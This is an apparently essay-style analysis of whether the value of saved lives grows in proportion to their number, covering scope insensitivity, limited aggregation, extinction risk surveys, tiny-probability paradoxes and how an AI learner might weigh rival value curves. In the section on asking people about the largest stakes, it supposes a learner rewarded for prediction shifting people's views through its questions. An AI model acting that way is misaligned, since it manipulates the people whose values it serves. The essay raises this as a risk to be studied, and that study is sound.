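Some philosophers and writers think the value of many lives follows from the value of one. Their argument has two premises:

- *Equality*: every life matters equally, so it makes no difference whose lives they are, only how many.
- *Independence*: the value of saving one more life doesn't depend on how many other lives exist or are at stake.

Equality lets us write the value of saving n lives as v(n). By independence, each further life adds v(1), the same premise that the nurse's record couldn't confirm. Adding up the n steps gives

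v(n) = n × v(1),

so value is proportional to number. Equality does less of the work than it seems to. On a bounded curve, too, any life can be swapped for any other without changing the total, so a person can believe in equality and still think that the billionth life adds almost nothing. Only independence rules that out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, has defended this conclusion in several online essays. In *One Life Against the World* (2007), he says that two human lives are twice as valuable as one, however valuable one is. He imagines a man who drags one of two deaf children off a railway line and then stops to drink a Pepsi, because he thinks he has already done something of unimaginable value. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that further lives don't matter, but it doesn't show that each life adds the same value. A man who valued the second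 child at 90 percent of the first would also pull both children to safety.

Yudkowsky's *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) comes closer to an argument for independence. He discusses an Israeli experiment in which people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight. He asks why, if the other seven children reduce the value of saving the one, the billions of children elsewhere don't reduce it too. He thinks a decision to save a life shouldn't depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the planet or the universe.

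Anyone who prefers a curve that flattens therefore has to say where the counting starts. If it starts again with each event, the total depends on what counts as one event. On the power curve n^0.22, ten disasters that each kill 1,000 people are about six times as bad as one disaster that kills 10,000. A machine using that curve could make the same deaths look less serious by classifying several disasters as one.

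If the curve instead covers everyone alive, the number of people far away affects local decisions. Suppose a machine values the total population N at ln(1 + N), and must either save 1,000 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 3,000. If nobody else exists, the certain rescue is better, with a value of 6.9 against an expected 4.0 for the gamble. If a million other people live safely on another planet, the gamble is better under the same formula. Few people would want a rescue decision to depend on the population of another planet.

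There is therefore a good argument for independence that doesn't require us to imagine a billion people. We only have to judge whether distant lives should affect the value of saving this one. But a person can find independence compelling in everyday rescues and still reject what it implies for enormous numbers.

### Distrusting intuitions about large numbers

Defenders of adding up often reply that nobody's intuitions about enormous numbers are very trustworthy. *Intuitions about large number cases* (Pummer 2013) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who says that even the best philosophers can't intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. He compares philosophers to bridge-builders, who could judge a log by eye but needed engineering theory to span a wide river with steel. Michael Huemer makes a similar point with a joke about a man who panics when an astronomer says the Sun will die in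 five billion years, then relaxes when she repeats the figure, because he thought she had said five million.

In *Against Large Number Scepticism*, Mogensen (2022) finds the case for this distrust unconvincing. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he says the joke may reflect how people think about time more than how they think about number, because few people worry about anything millions of years away. He would react very differently if he learned that a war between the United States and China would kill five billion people rather than five million. He also points out that the starkest results on scope insensitivity come from studies in which people evaluate options separately, whereas philosophers compare a huge number of small harms and one large harm side by side.

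Mogensen's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspects that people still picture one typical victim on each side. Mogensen replies that if they did only that, they should see no reason to save five people rather than one, but nearly everyone does. He claims only that existing research doesn't discredit such intuitions, not that he has shown them to be reliable.

Pummer accepts for the sake of argument that people can't imagine very large numbers, and asks what they would think if they could. He compares one person suffering two years of excruciating torture with many people each suffering a minute of mild pain from a hangnail. Many people feel that no number of hangnails would be worse. Pummer asks them to start with a total of 4 years of hangnail pain, then double it repeatedly up to 128. He argues that if the hangnails became worse at some number, people's confidence that the torture is worse should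 fall as they approach it. His own confidence stays the same, and he thinks many other people's does too. He concludes that these people would probably still rank the torture as worse if they could imagine any number.

The weakness is that 128 years may be far below the point where the answer would change. Pummer considers a rival argument that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, and that this ratio should hold for longer periods. At that ratio, two years of torture would match about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years' worth. The 128 years are about a ten-thousandth of that total. Even a year of hangnail pain for each of 60,000 people in a stadium would be only a twentieth. We would expect a reader's confidence to stay unchanged over so small a part of the range whether or not they think the badness of hangnail pains adds up.

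Pummer rejects the fixed ratio because many people lose confidence in it once the torture lasts minutes or hours. That objection is harder to dismiss, since people can imagine an hour of torture fairly well. It also concerns the difference between kinds of pain, not just the size of a number.

Distrusting these intuitions doesn't by itself support a proportional value curve. As Pummer notes, even the sceptics allow claims that follow from a simple principle, such as that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000. But the principle that more pains are worse only ranks the two outcomes. The claim that one is 70,000 times as bad as the other also requires independence.

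### Many small harms against one large harm

Few philosophers object to counting lives when every life faces the same threat. John Taurek did, arguing that if we can save either five people or one other person, we should toss a coin so that each has an equal chance. Mogensen describes this as a minority view. *Limited aggregation* is more popular. It holds that similar harms to different people add up, but no number of trivial harms can outweigh a very serious one. On this view, to use two of Mogensen's examples, we should save someone from an early death rather than give any number of people a lick of a lollipop, and we should spare a man a severe electrocution even if hundreds of millions of people then miss the World Cup final on television.

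A machine that affected the whole world would meet this problem constantly. Saving each of eight billion people one minute in a queue would save about 15,200 years in total, or 190 lifetimes of 80 years. A machine that simply added up time would let 100 people die to save those minutes. Many people would be appalled, even if they understood how much time was involved.

Yudkowsky objects to any rule that gives one kind of value strict priority. He cites the computer scientist Peter Norvig's remark about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law forbids them to harm humans or let humans come to harm. If that law had absolute priority, the other laws would never affect what the robots did, because there would always be some tiny risk to a human to deal with first. This is a serious problem for a rule that any chance of death outweighs any amount of convenience. It doesn't refute the weaker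 idea that small harms add up toward a ceiling, because on that view small harms still matter when no one's life is at stake.

Risk also creates a difficulty for limited aggregation. Wiblin points out that people die building stadiums and driving to matches, and that viewers together spend roughly 1,400 lifetimes watching a single final. If no amount of entertainment could justify a death, it would be hard to permit the World Cup. Mogensen describes a reply by the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that the strength of a person's claim against a harm is proportional to the chance that they will suffer it. Before construction starts, no individual worker is likely to die, so nobody has an overwhelming claim against building the stadium. The man facing electrocution does have such a claim, because he is certain to suffer.

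Wiblin objects that a sufficiently good model of the world could predict exactly who would die in each building project. If nobody could use the prediction to save those people, Frick's reply would imply that projects once permissible were now forbidden, although the same number of people would die. This would be awkward for a machine whose predictions kept improving. Mogensen still has a strong intuition for limited aggregation, but he isn't sure he accepts the view, largely because it is so hard to apply under risk.

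In the eight-billion example, limited aggregation makes no difference, because everyone on both sides faces death. Limited aggregation matters when a machine has to weigh deaths against much smaller harms, so a learner can't assume that one value curve for lives covers every trade-off between lives and other goods.

### When the last lives count for more

Independence can also fail in the opposite direction, because for some goods the final losses count for more than the earlier ones. De Font-Reaulx mentions the preservation of the tiger among the things people seem to value. If 4,000 tigers remain, losing the last 100 would be worse than losing the first 100, because it would end the species. Losing the last speakers of a language is similar, because the language and its stories have value beyond that of the people who know them.

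The same may be true of human extinction, because it would end every culture and prevent any later generations. The death of all eight billion people could then be far more than 8,000 times as bad as the death of one million, and the acceptable risk could fall below the earlier limit of 1 in 8,000.

Someone who believes in independence can answer by treating the two losses separately:

badness = number of deaths + E, if everyone dies,

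where E is the additional loss from humanity's end. Individual lives still add up, and E covers whatever isn't a sum of present lives. The trouble is that ordinary choices, such as buying a smoke alarm, provide no direct evidence about E.

One way to estimate it is to redo the sum and include people who could live in the future. The online essay *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* lists several possible counts. The table applies them to the eight-billion example and leaves out any descendants of the one million people the machine could save.

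| Lives that extinction would cost | Largest acceptable risk to save one million people |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 1 in 8,000 |
| 80 billion people over the next ten generations | 1 in 80,000 |
| 625 quadrillion people who could ever be born | 1 in 625 billion |
| 10^46 people, including digital people | 1 in 10^40 |

All four rows use the same straight line and differ only in whose lives count, which changes the answer by a factor of more than 10^36. The table also assumes that creating a life is worth as much as preventing a death. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Yudkowsky says the two aren't equal, but that creating a life is worth more than a tenth as much as saving one. Holden Karnofsky replies that whether to use such a multiplier at all is debatable. Even if they agreed on a figure, it would matter far less than the choice of row.

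Many philosophers would reject the last three rows. Mogensen is attracted to the view that there is no obligation to bring happy people into existence just to add welfare to the world. A learner could accept every step of the argument for adding up and still be unable to choose between these positions.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Another problem arises when a machine multiplies very large totals by probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces her chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, she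 holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than one time in 10^21, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three uncomfortable features:

- A *reckless* theory will always give up a certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
- A *timid* theory will sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize in order to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
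- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A learner that adds up lives and maximises expected value is reckless. It prefers a plan that succeeds with probability p to the certain rescue of x people whenever the plan would save more than x/p lives. Beckstead and Thomas note that the philosopher Wilkinson calls nearly the same property *fanaticism*. If 10^46 future lives count in full, the learner prefers any plan that raises their probability by more than 1 in 10^40 to saving a million people for certain. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so the learner could abandon a million people because of an error in its arithmetic.

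A bounded value curve prevents this but makes the machine timid. Beckstead and Thomas say that timid theories can make the best action depend on what happened in remote regions of space and time. The same objection applies to a logarithmic curve over everyone alive. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that badness has a limit, since extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

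Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, this protects people from *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger promises an enormous but extremely unlikely reward in return for someone's wallet. Suppose the dying woman ignores any chance below one in a million. She then accepts 13,808 exchanges and refuses the next, which would lower her chance from just above the threshold to just below it. She would refuse however large the prize, so this rule is timid too. A machine could also go wrong by applying the rule to one decision at a time. If it took 10,000 risks of extinction, each one in ten million, it would ignore them all, even though the total risk would be about one in a thousand.

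Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who are unsure between the two kinds of theory, and who handle that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, will be reckless if they give any credence at all to a reckless theory. A learner that was 99 percent sure of a bounded curve could therefore still behave as if value had no limit. The trouble comes from combining proportional value with expected value, so these results don't show that lives fail to add up. But a designer who accepts the argument for adding up needs a further rule about very small probabilities, and can't derive that rule from the value of one life.

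### Torture against dust specks

Yudkowsky's *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007) tests all of these ideas by asking whether it is worse for one person to endure 50 years of horrible torture or for each of 3^^^3 people to get a speck of dust in the eye. 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 3³, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of three about 7.6 trillion levels high. The question assumes that the specks have no further effects, such as car accidents. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse, and says that with a number this large we hardly need to know what the harm is, only that it is bad.

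Suppose a learner has worked out from small-scale choices that the torture is 10^15 times as bad as a single speck. The table shows how many specks would then be as bad as the torture.

| Value curve for specks | Specks needed to match the torture |
|---|---|
| Linear | 10^15 |
| Power, n^0.22 | about 10^68 |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + n) | a number with about 300 trillion digits |
| Bounded, with a ceiling below the torture | no number is enough |

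3^^^3 is far larger than any of these numbers. A learner that corrects scope insensitivity everywhere, and so uses the linear curve, will choose the torture. Surprisingly, so will a learner that corrects nothing and keeps the nearly flat power curve. The choice depends on whether the curve has a ceiling, and surveys about small numbers can't show whether it has one.

People who prefer the specks may not be making a mistake about size. A comment on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* argues that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events, which no single person experiences together. Someone could hold this view about what matters while fully understanding the number. A learner designed to treat every levelling-off of concern at large numbers as a bias would overrule the view without having found an error in it.

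Defenders of the torture verdict often argue in small steps. It seems worse to torture 1,000 people for one second less than 50 years than to torture one person for 50 years, and worse still to torture a million people for two seconds less, and so on. After about 1.6 billion steps, the torture lasts one second and the number of people has nearly five billion digits. Further steps can weaken the pain until it is no worse than a speck. Even a tower of threes four levels high has 3.6 trillion digits, so the steps never come close to running out of people. Anyone who resists the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from each step to the next. Pummer's readers might reject the step where excruciating pain becomes merely annoying, but they would have to explain why such a slight change matters so much.

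Asking people to reflect may not produce a single verdict either. Suppose we ask each of the 3^^^3 people whether they would rather have a speck for certain or a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of being the one tortured. Most would surely take the chance, since people accept far greater risks when they go out to buy a newspaper. If everyone does, and a lottery then picks the victim, they have all agreed to an arrangement in which one person is tortured. On Frick's approach, this arrangement could be acceptable before the draw and unacceptable once the victim is known. So a learner that relies on people's considered judgment could choose the torture or the specks, depending on which version of the question people were asked.

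Years of argument haven't produced agreement. Yudkowsky and Pummer both thought carefully about cases of this kind and reached different conclusions. Nearly two decades after the original question, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defended the torture verdict in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, and readers were still rejecting it. If reflective people continue to disagree, designers have to decide whose reflection counts or how to combine conflicting answers.

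With only eight billion people, the linear learner would choose the specks too, because together they would be less than a hundred-thousandth as bad as the torture. But even with that many people, the learners could disagree if the small harm were larger, such as the minute in a queue. The linear learner would accept 100 deaths to save everyone that minute, while a learner guided by considered judgment might refuse, especially if it knew which 100 people would die.

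## Can the learner simply ask people about the largest stakes?

People can answer questions about choices nobody has faced, such as one between one billion lives and ten billion. A learner could therefore ask them directly how bad the largest losses would be, instead of extrapolating. It would especially need to ask about E, the additional loss if humanity ended, because ordinary choices provide no direct evidence about it.

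### Losing most people and losing everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a similar question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They chose 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent or the one between 80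 and 100 percent. Anyone who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers questioned 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They randomly gave each person one version of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that survivors might recover and have a long future. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

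| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. About a sixth of the British participants who saw the plain question did not give that ranking. If we include everyone, the British figures are 19 percent for the plain question, 39 percent for the reminder and 67 percent for the utopian future, so the exclusions don't explain the pattern.

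Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the claim about immediate victims, since they make death and suffering less prominent, although the effect of sterility in the US sample was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

A learner should interpret the effects of the reminder and the utopian future differently. The utopian version describes better outcomes than the plain one, so a person can answer the two differently without contradiction. The reminder mostly spells out what the plain version already implies, since a species that has died out has no future. If people would answer differently with and without the reminder, one of the answers looks like a mistake. Schubert and colleagues suspect it is the answer given without the reminder. But the reminder also directed people's attention,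 and nothing similar directed it to the billions who would die in the smaller catastrophe. The reminder may also have changed some people's minds about whether the survivors could recover.

None of the versions asked people to reflect. The evidence about reflection is a correlation. People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States, where 1 would mean no relationship. The British figure may be a misprint, because the coefficient printed beside it implies about 1.16. High scorers may also differ in education or interests, so we can't infer that a given person would change their answer after more thought.

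### How much one answer reveals

Suppose a woman thinks that deaths add up in proportion and that extinction brings the additional loss E. If N people are alive and the smaller catastrophe kills a share f of them, then

first difference = f × N

second difference = (1 − f) × N + E.

She finds extinction uniquely bad if E is greater than (2f − 1) × N. If f is 0.8 and N is eight billion people, E must be worth more than 4.8 billion deaths.

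Most people chose the first difference when asked the plain question. If this woman did too, her E is at most 4.8 billion deaths. In the eight-billion example, the largest risk of extinction she would accept to save one million people is then between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 12,800. This range is narrow, but it holds only if she counts every death equally. All four value curves predict that she would choose the first difference even if E were zero. If she values deaths by the power curve n^0.22, her answer is compatible with an acceptable risk of 7 to 14 percent.

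When people choose the second difference, the learner gets a minimum for E but no maximum. Researchers could raise f towards 1, as Parfit did, but the threshold would never exceed N, which is eight billion deaths. Someone who counts 80 billion future lives would therefore give the same answer to every version of the question as someone who counts 10^46.

To measure a larger E, researchers have to ask for a number, such as how much people would spend to prevent extinction or what risk of it they would accept. They have asked some such questions, and the results were less orderly.

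### Budgets, probabilities and payments

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risks. The median answer was 11 percent, compared with an estimated 2 percent at present. Respondents were giving opinions about a global budget rather than offering their own money.

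The mean answer was 23 percent, about twice the median, so how researchers treat extreme answers matters here, as it did in the bird survey. In Finkel and Johnson's (2018) survey about government regulation, the average valuation ranged from $5.5 million to $31.5 million depending on how the researchers treated outliers.

Coleman and colleagues also asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction was 20 percent without the city question and 9.5 percent after it.

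Comparing the two disasters therefore made people take extinction more seriously, but nowhere near in proportion to the lives at stake. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If priority depended on expected deaths, even someone who required certainty for the city would require a probability of only 1 in 8,000 for extinction. The median of 9.5 percent is 760 times that. A respondent could object that even the certain loss of a city wouldn't be society's highest priority, because disease and poverty kill far more people over a century, but the question couldn't record that view because the highest answer it allowed was 100 percent.

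In early 2018, Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues (2022, *Willingness to pay for health gains*) asked about 500 people in each of six European countries how much they would pay in monthly tax for an early warning system for infectious diseases. Depending on the scenario, the system would cut a person's risk of infection from 4 to 2 percent, from 4 percent to zero, or from 60 to 20 percent. Infection meant a year of worse health in some scenarios and immediate death in others.

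People offered more for larger reductions in risk, but not in proportion. For the basic scenario, the estimated payment was €17,400 per year of healthy life gained. As in the drinking-water survey, the payment per year would change with the size of the gain, so a learner couldn't apply this figure to every pandemic. Another limitation is that the survey varied each person's own risk, and people may respond differently to the number of other people who would die.

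Economists calculate the very large figures they publish for willingness to pay to avoid extinction, rather than asking people. Jones multiplies a risk by the official value of a life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who acts for a representative person, and finds that removing an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction from AI is worth 70 percent or more of yearly consumption. A learner that treated these figures as survey results would be mistaking economists' assumptions about value for what people say they want.

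### Does the question create the preference?

A person answering a survey may be reporting a preference they already have, with some error, or forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the latter a *constructed preference*. If people are reporting existing preferences, differently worded questions should get roughly the same answer once the errors average out, whereas if they are constructing preferences, the wording and order of the questions should affect their answers.

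Coleman and colleagues' results look more like constructed preferences, at least on how much extinction matters compared with other problems. Among the 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risks should be society's very highest priority. But 71 percent said that extinction would have to be more likely than they believed it was to deserve that priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers, which contradict each other. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

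Two of their experiments also asked people how to divide limited resources between extinction risks and five current problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). The control groups averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. The first group had just considered a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while the second had begun by estimating how likely extinction was. The samples differed too, so we can't be sure that the earlier questions caused the gap. But the gap is far larger than the effect of asking about the city first, which raised the average only from +0.54 to +0.64 and was not significant.

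People are more consistent about the direction of their preference than about its strength. In three surveys by Coleman and colleagues and one by Schubert and colleagues, between 66 and 78 percent of respondents said that human extinction would be bad. Most people probably do prefer that humanity not go extinct, but have never decided how much they would give up to prevent it.

*Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* supports this reading with evidence from more ordinary threats. The average amounts people offered to deal with 16 threats to health or the environment closely followed ratings of importance, much as in Kahneman and Ritov's museum study. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had. People's attitudes to the cause of a disaster can therefore affect how much they offer, and a value curve based only on the number of deaths would miss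 this effect. People might well give different answers about extinction by AI and extinction by an asteroid.

If people construct their answers when asked, averaging over many wordings won't uncover a true value. Suppose a learner gave half of a British sample the plain question and the other half the version with the reminder. About 37 percent would consider extinction uniquely bad. If nine tenths saw the reminder, the figure would be about 48 percent. The average depends on the mix of questions the designers choose, and they can't work out the right mix from people's answers.

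### When there may be no preference to predict

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that for some choices, the personal data an AI would need to predict what someone would value do not exist. He assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever data it has, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

His main examples are *transformative choices*, such as whether to become a parent. According to the philosopher L. A. Paul, people can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, and parenthood may change what they care about. A machine could study people who already have children, but their ratings aren't on the same scale as those of the person deciding, and they measure what parenthood was worth to those parents. It could also study the person's own messages and photographs, but it couldn't infer the value of parenthood to that person from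 these without a general rule, such as that people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more. So the prediction relies either on other people's values for parenthood or on the person's own values for other outcomes. Past choices don't help either, because people who didn't know which option was better for them couldn't have revealed it by choosing.

Large stakes are harder in one respect, because a learner can ask millions of parents about parenthood but nobody has lived through human extinction. But Villiger's argument is about the value of living through an outcome, which is only part of the outcome's value. A person can judge that a billion deaths would be terrible without knowing what it is like to witness them, because what matters is mostly what happens to the victims. The argument applies more strongly to futures that would change the people who live in them, such as a civilisation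 of digital minds. Present people may not know what such lives would be like, and their descendants may value them differently. A machine would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, which Villiger considers an ethical question that prediction can't answer.

Villiger also discusses choices in which people know the options well but can't rank them. The philosopher Ruth Chang says that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Careers in medicine and philosophy may be on a par, because helping others and pursuing truth are different kinds of value. On Chang's view, a person can commit to one option, which creates a new reason for choosing it, or drift into one without committing. Villiger thinks parity is almost impossible to detect from behaviour, because someone who commits to tennis over football later chooses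 like a person who preferred tennis all along, and someone who drifts looks indifferent.

A learner could do a little better by asking about slightly improved options. Suppose a man can't choose between saving 10,000 lives and preserving the language and stories of a people whose last speakers are dying. If he were indifferent, he would choose to save the lives once there were 10,001 of them. If he still can't choose, the options may be on a par, or he may be unsure of his own values. The learner might not be able to tell which by asking more questions.

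Parity seems unlikely when the options differ only in the number of lives, because nearly everyone would rather save more. It is much more plausible for E, which includes the loss of every culture and all later generations. A person may have no exact number of present deaths that they would consider as bad as that loss. If so, a learner that assigned a single number would be adding a preference the person doesn't have.

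A machine that asks people about the largest stakes can also change their views. Villiger describes how a film service can make its predictions more accurate by repeatedly recommending films that a viewer doesn't yet like, until the viewer grows to like them. A learner rewarded for predicting people's views on extinction could similarly shift those views through the questions it chose. Villiger is more positive about conversations in which an AI helps people find their own reasons. The AI may suggest reasons, provided that people judge and adopt them for themselves. Such conversations may be a good way for people to decide what they value, but the machine would then have helped to form the preference it was supposed to learn.

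### What would make the answers more trustworthy

To give useful answers about scope, people should at least see several sizes together. Schubert and colleagues showed all three outcomes side by side, so ignorance of the alternatives can't explain their results. Coleman and colleagues' city question goes further by putting a smaller number of deaths directly before a larger one. It changed the probability people required but not how they divided resources, so a comparison can improve one answer without changing a closely related one.

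Time and information might help too, but a short lesson can change what people believe about a danger without changing how much they say it matters. Coleman and colleagues gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in calculating expected value. Most of those trained solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers then told them to use the method. The training lowered their median estimate of the risk of extinction from 12 to 5 percent, but it made no significant difference to the probability of extinction they required or to how they divided resources. Some participants may not have been able to transfer the method from a volcano to extinction, and others may have understood it and disagreed with what it implied.

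At a longer event at Harvard in March 2026, people heard a talk about extinction from AI, a two-sided conversation and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70 percent. They had chosen to attend, and the survey covered the probability and priority of the risk, so the results are little evidence of how much worse they thought extinction would be than a smaller disaster.

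Answers should also stay the same when the wording changes but the outcome doesn't. Pollsters already check this for policy questions. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters about regulating AI, worded several of its questions in more than one way, and presented most policy options alongside the strongest objections to them. Researchers could do the same for valuations, although support for a law doesn't reveal how someone values a billion lives. Consistent answers would be encouraging but not conclusive, because people may compress large numbers under every wording.

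A more informative study would ask the same people about one million, one billion and eight billion deaths side by side. It would describe each loss once by the number who die and once by the number who survive, then repeat the questions after several weeks in which people could hear opposing arguments. The studies described here tried parts of this, but none combined them. If people's answers became stable and agreed across both descriptions, a learner would have some reason to treat them as considered judgments. If the answers instead depended on which description people had seen last, asking more people would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

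## How should a machine act while it is unsure about large stakes?

A machine may have to act long before anyone knows how value grows as the number of lives at stake rises from thousands to billions. Its designers could give it a rule for acting under several possible value curves at once, or restrict it so that it seldom needs such a rule.

### Averaging over value curves

The simplest rule is to take a weighted average. The designers give each curve a *credence*, meaning how likely they think it is to be right. They multiply an outcome's value on each curve by that curve's credence and add up the results.

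Suppose the linear curve has a credence of 10 percent and the logarithmic curve 90 percent. The machine faces the earlier choice, in which it can save one million people only by taking some risk of killing all eight billion. Used alone, the linear curve allows a risk of up to 1 in 8,000, and the logarithmic curve allows up to 61 percent.

To average the curves, the designers first have to put them on a common scale. They could make one death equally bad on both:

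| Outcome | Linear curve | Logarithmic curve | Average, weighted 10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One million deaths | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100,018 |
| Eight billion deaths | 8,000,000,000 | 32.9 | 800,000,030 |

The largest acceptable risk is 100,018 ÷ 800,000,030, or about 1 in 8,000, which is about what it would be if the machine considered only the linear curve. Even if the machine gave the linear curve a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the acceptable risk would be about 0.3 percent instead of 61 percent.

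Now suppose the designers make the loss of everyone equally bad on both curves, and call it 1. One million deaths then come to 0.000125 on the linear curve and 0.606 on the logarithmic one. The acceptable risk is

0.1 × 0.000125 + 0.9 × 0.606 ≈ 55 percent.

The designers' beliefs about the curves are the same in both calculations, but changing only the units makes the machine accept more than 4,000 times as much risk.

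Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, find the first pattern in population ethics. As the number of lives at stake grows, averaging across moral theories increasingly favours those that add up everyone's welfare, even for someone who thinks those theories are probably wrong. This effect depends on the size of the numbers, so averaging would also favour any other theory that assigned large enough ones. That weakens the case some people will make for the result as a sensible hedge against the possibility that every life counts in full.

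### Choosing the common scale

The choice of scale is a further normative assumption. Multiplying every value on a curve by ten doesn't change which choices it recommends, so people's choices can't show how a unit on one curve compares with a unit on another. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that economists have long had the same problem when comparing people's preferences. Alice's choices show that she prefers coffee to tea and Bob's that he prefers beer to vodka, but not whose preference is stronger. Several philosophers think such comparisons between ethical theories are never or almost never possible.

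One reason to fix the value of one life is that the learner has plenty of evidence about what people will give up to save one person, and both curves have to fit it. But someone who moves from the linear curve to the logarithmic one might have decided that billions of deaths matter less than they thought, which keeps the value of one life fixed, or that the first few deaths matter more, which allows it to rise.

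Philosophers have proposed rules that set the scale by a statistical property of each theory's values. Ted Lockhart's rule gives every theory the same range between its best and worst options. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each mentioned an alternative while arguing that this choice is arbitrary. Sen's amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the average, and Sepielli's the distance from the average to the best. *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours equalising the variance, a measure of how widely the values are spread. Its main argument is that this best captures the idea of giving each theory an equal say.

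Any of these rules can be applied *narrowly*, to the options in one decision, or *broadly*, across all the decisions the machine might face. In the eight-billion example there are only two options, so every narrow rule makes the gap between them equally large on both curves. The curve with the higher credence then always prevails:

| What the designers equalise | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
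| The badness of one death | 1 in 8,000 |
| The badness of one million deaths | 1 in 800 |
| The badness of losing everyone | 55% |
| The gap between the two options in this decision | 61% |

Narrow rules can also make the machine's preferences circular, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The broad version avoids this, but its results depend on which decisions the designers expect. Suppose they equalise the average range, and nearly all the machine's decisions are between one death and none. The acceptable risk is about 1 in 3,300 if one decision in a million is between everyone's death and none, and about 14 percent if one in a thousand is. But how often a machine faces such decisions surely has no bearing on how bad the deaths would be.

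Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equalising the variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all plausible. Several other methods that avoid direct comparisons between theories have the same problem. Giving the linear and logarithmic curves equal influence may also be the wrong aim, because it ignores the possibility that far more is at stake in human extinction if the linear curve is right.

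### Leaving some options unranked

The designers could refuse to set an exchange rate between goals. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a single objective that ranks every outcome. He worries that any fixed exchange rate between two goals will eventually let one completely outweigh the other. For example, a rate between total and average wellbeing that seems reasonable today could make the average irrelevant once technology allowed a much larger population.

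One of his alternatives is a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. With our two curves, the machine could rank one option above another only if it ranks higher on both curves. It would then act if the risk of extinction was below 1 in 8,000, refuse if it was above 61 percent, and have no ranking in between.

Eckersley also proves that escaping a circle of judgments requires being unsure about at least two of the comparisons in it. In the argument that moves from torture to dust specks in small steps, someone who accepts every step but still thinks the torture is worse has judgments that form a circle. Being unsure only about torture versus specks doesn't help, because the steps together still imply an answer to that comparison.

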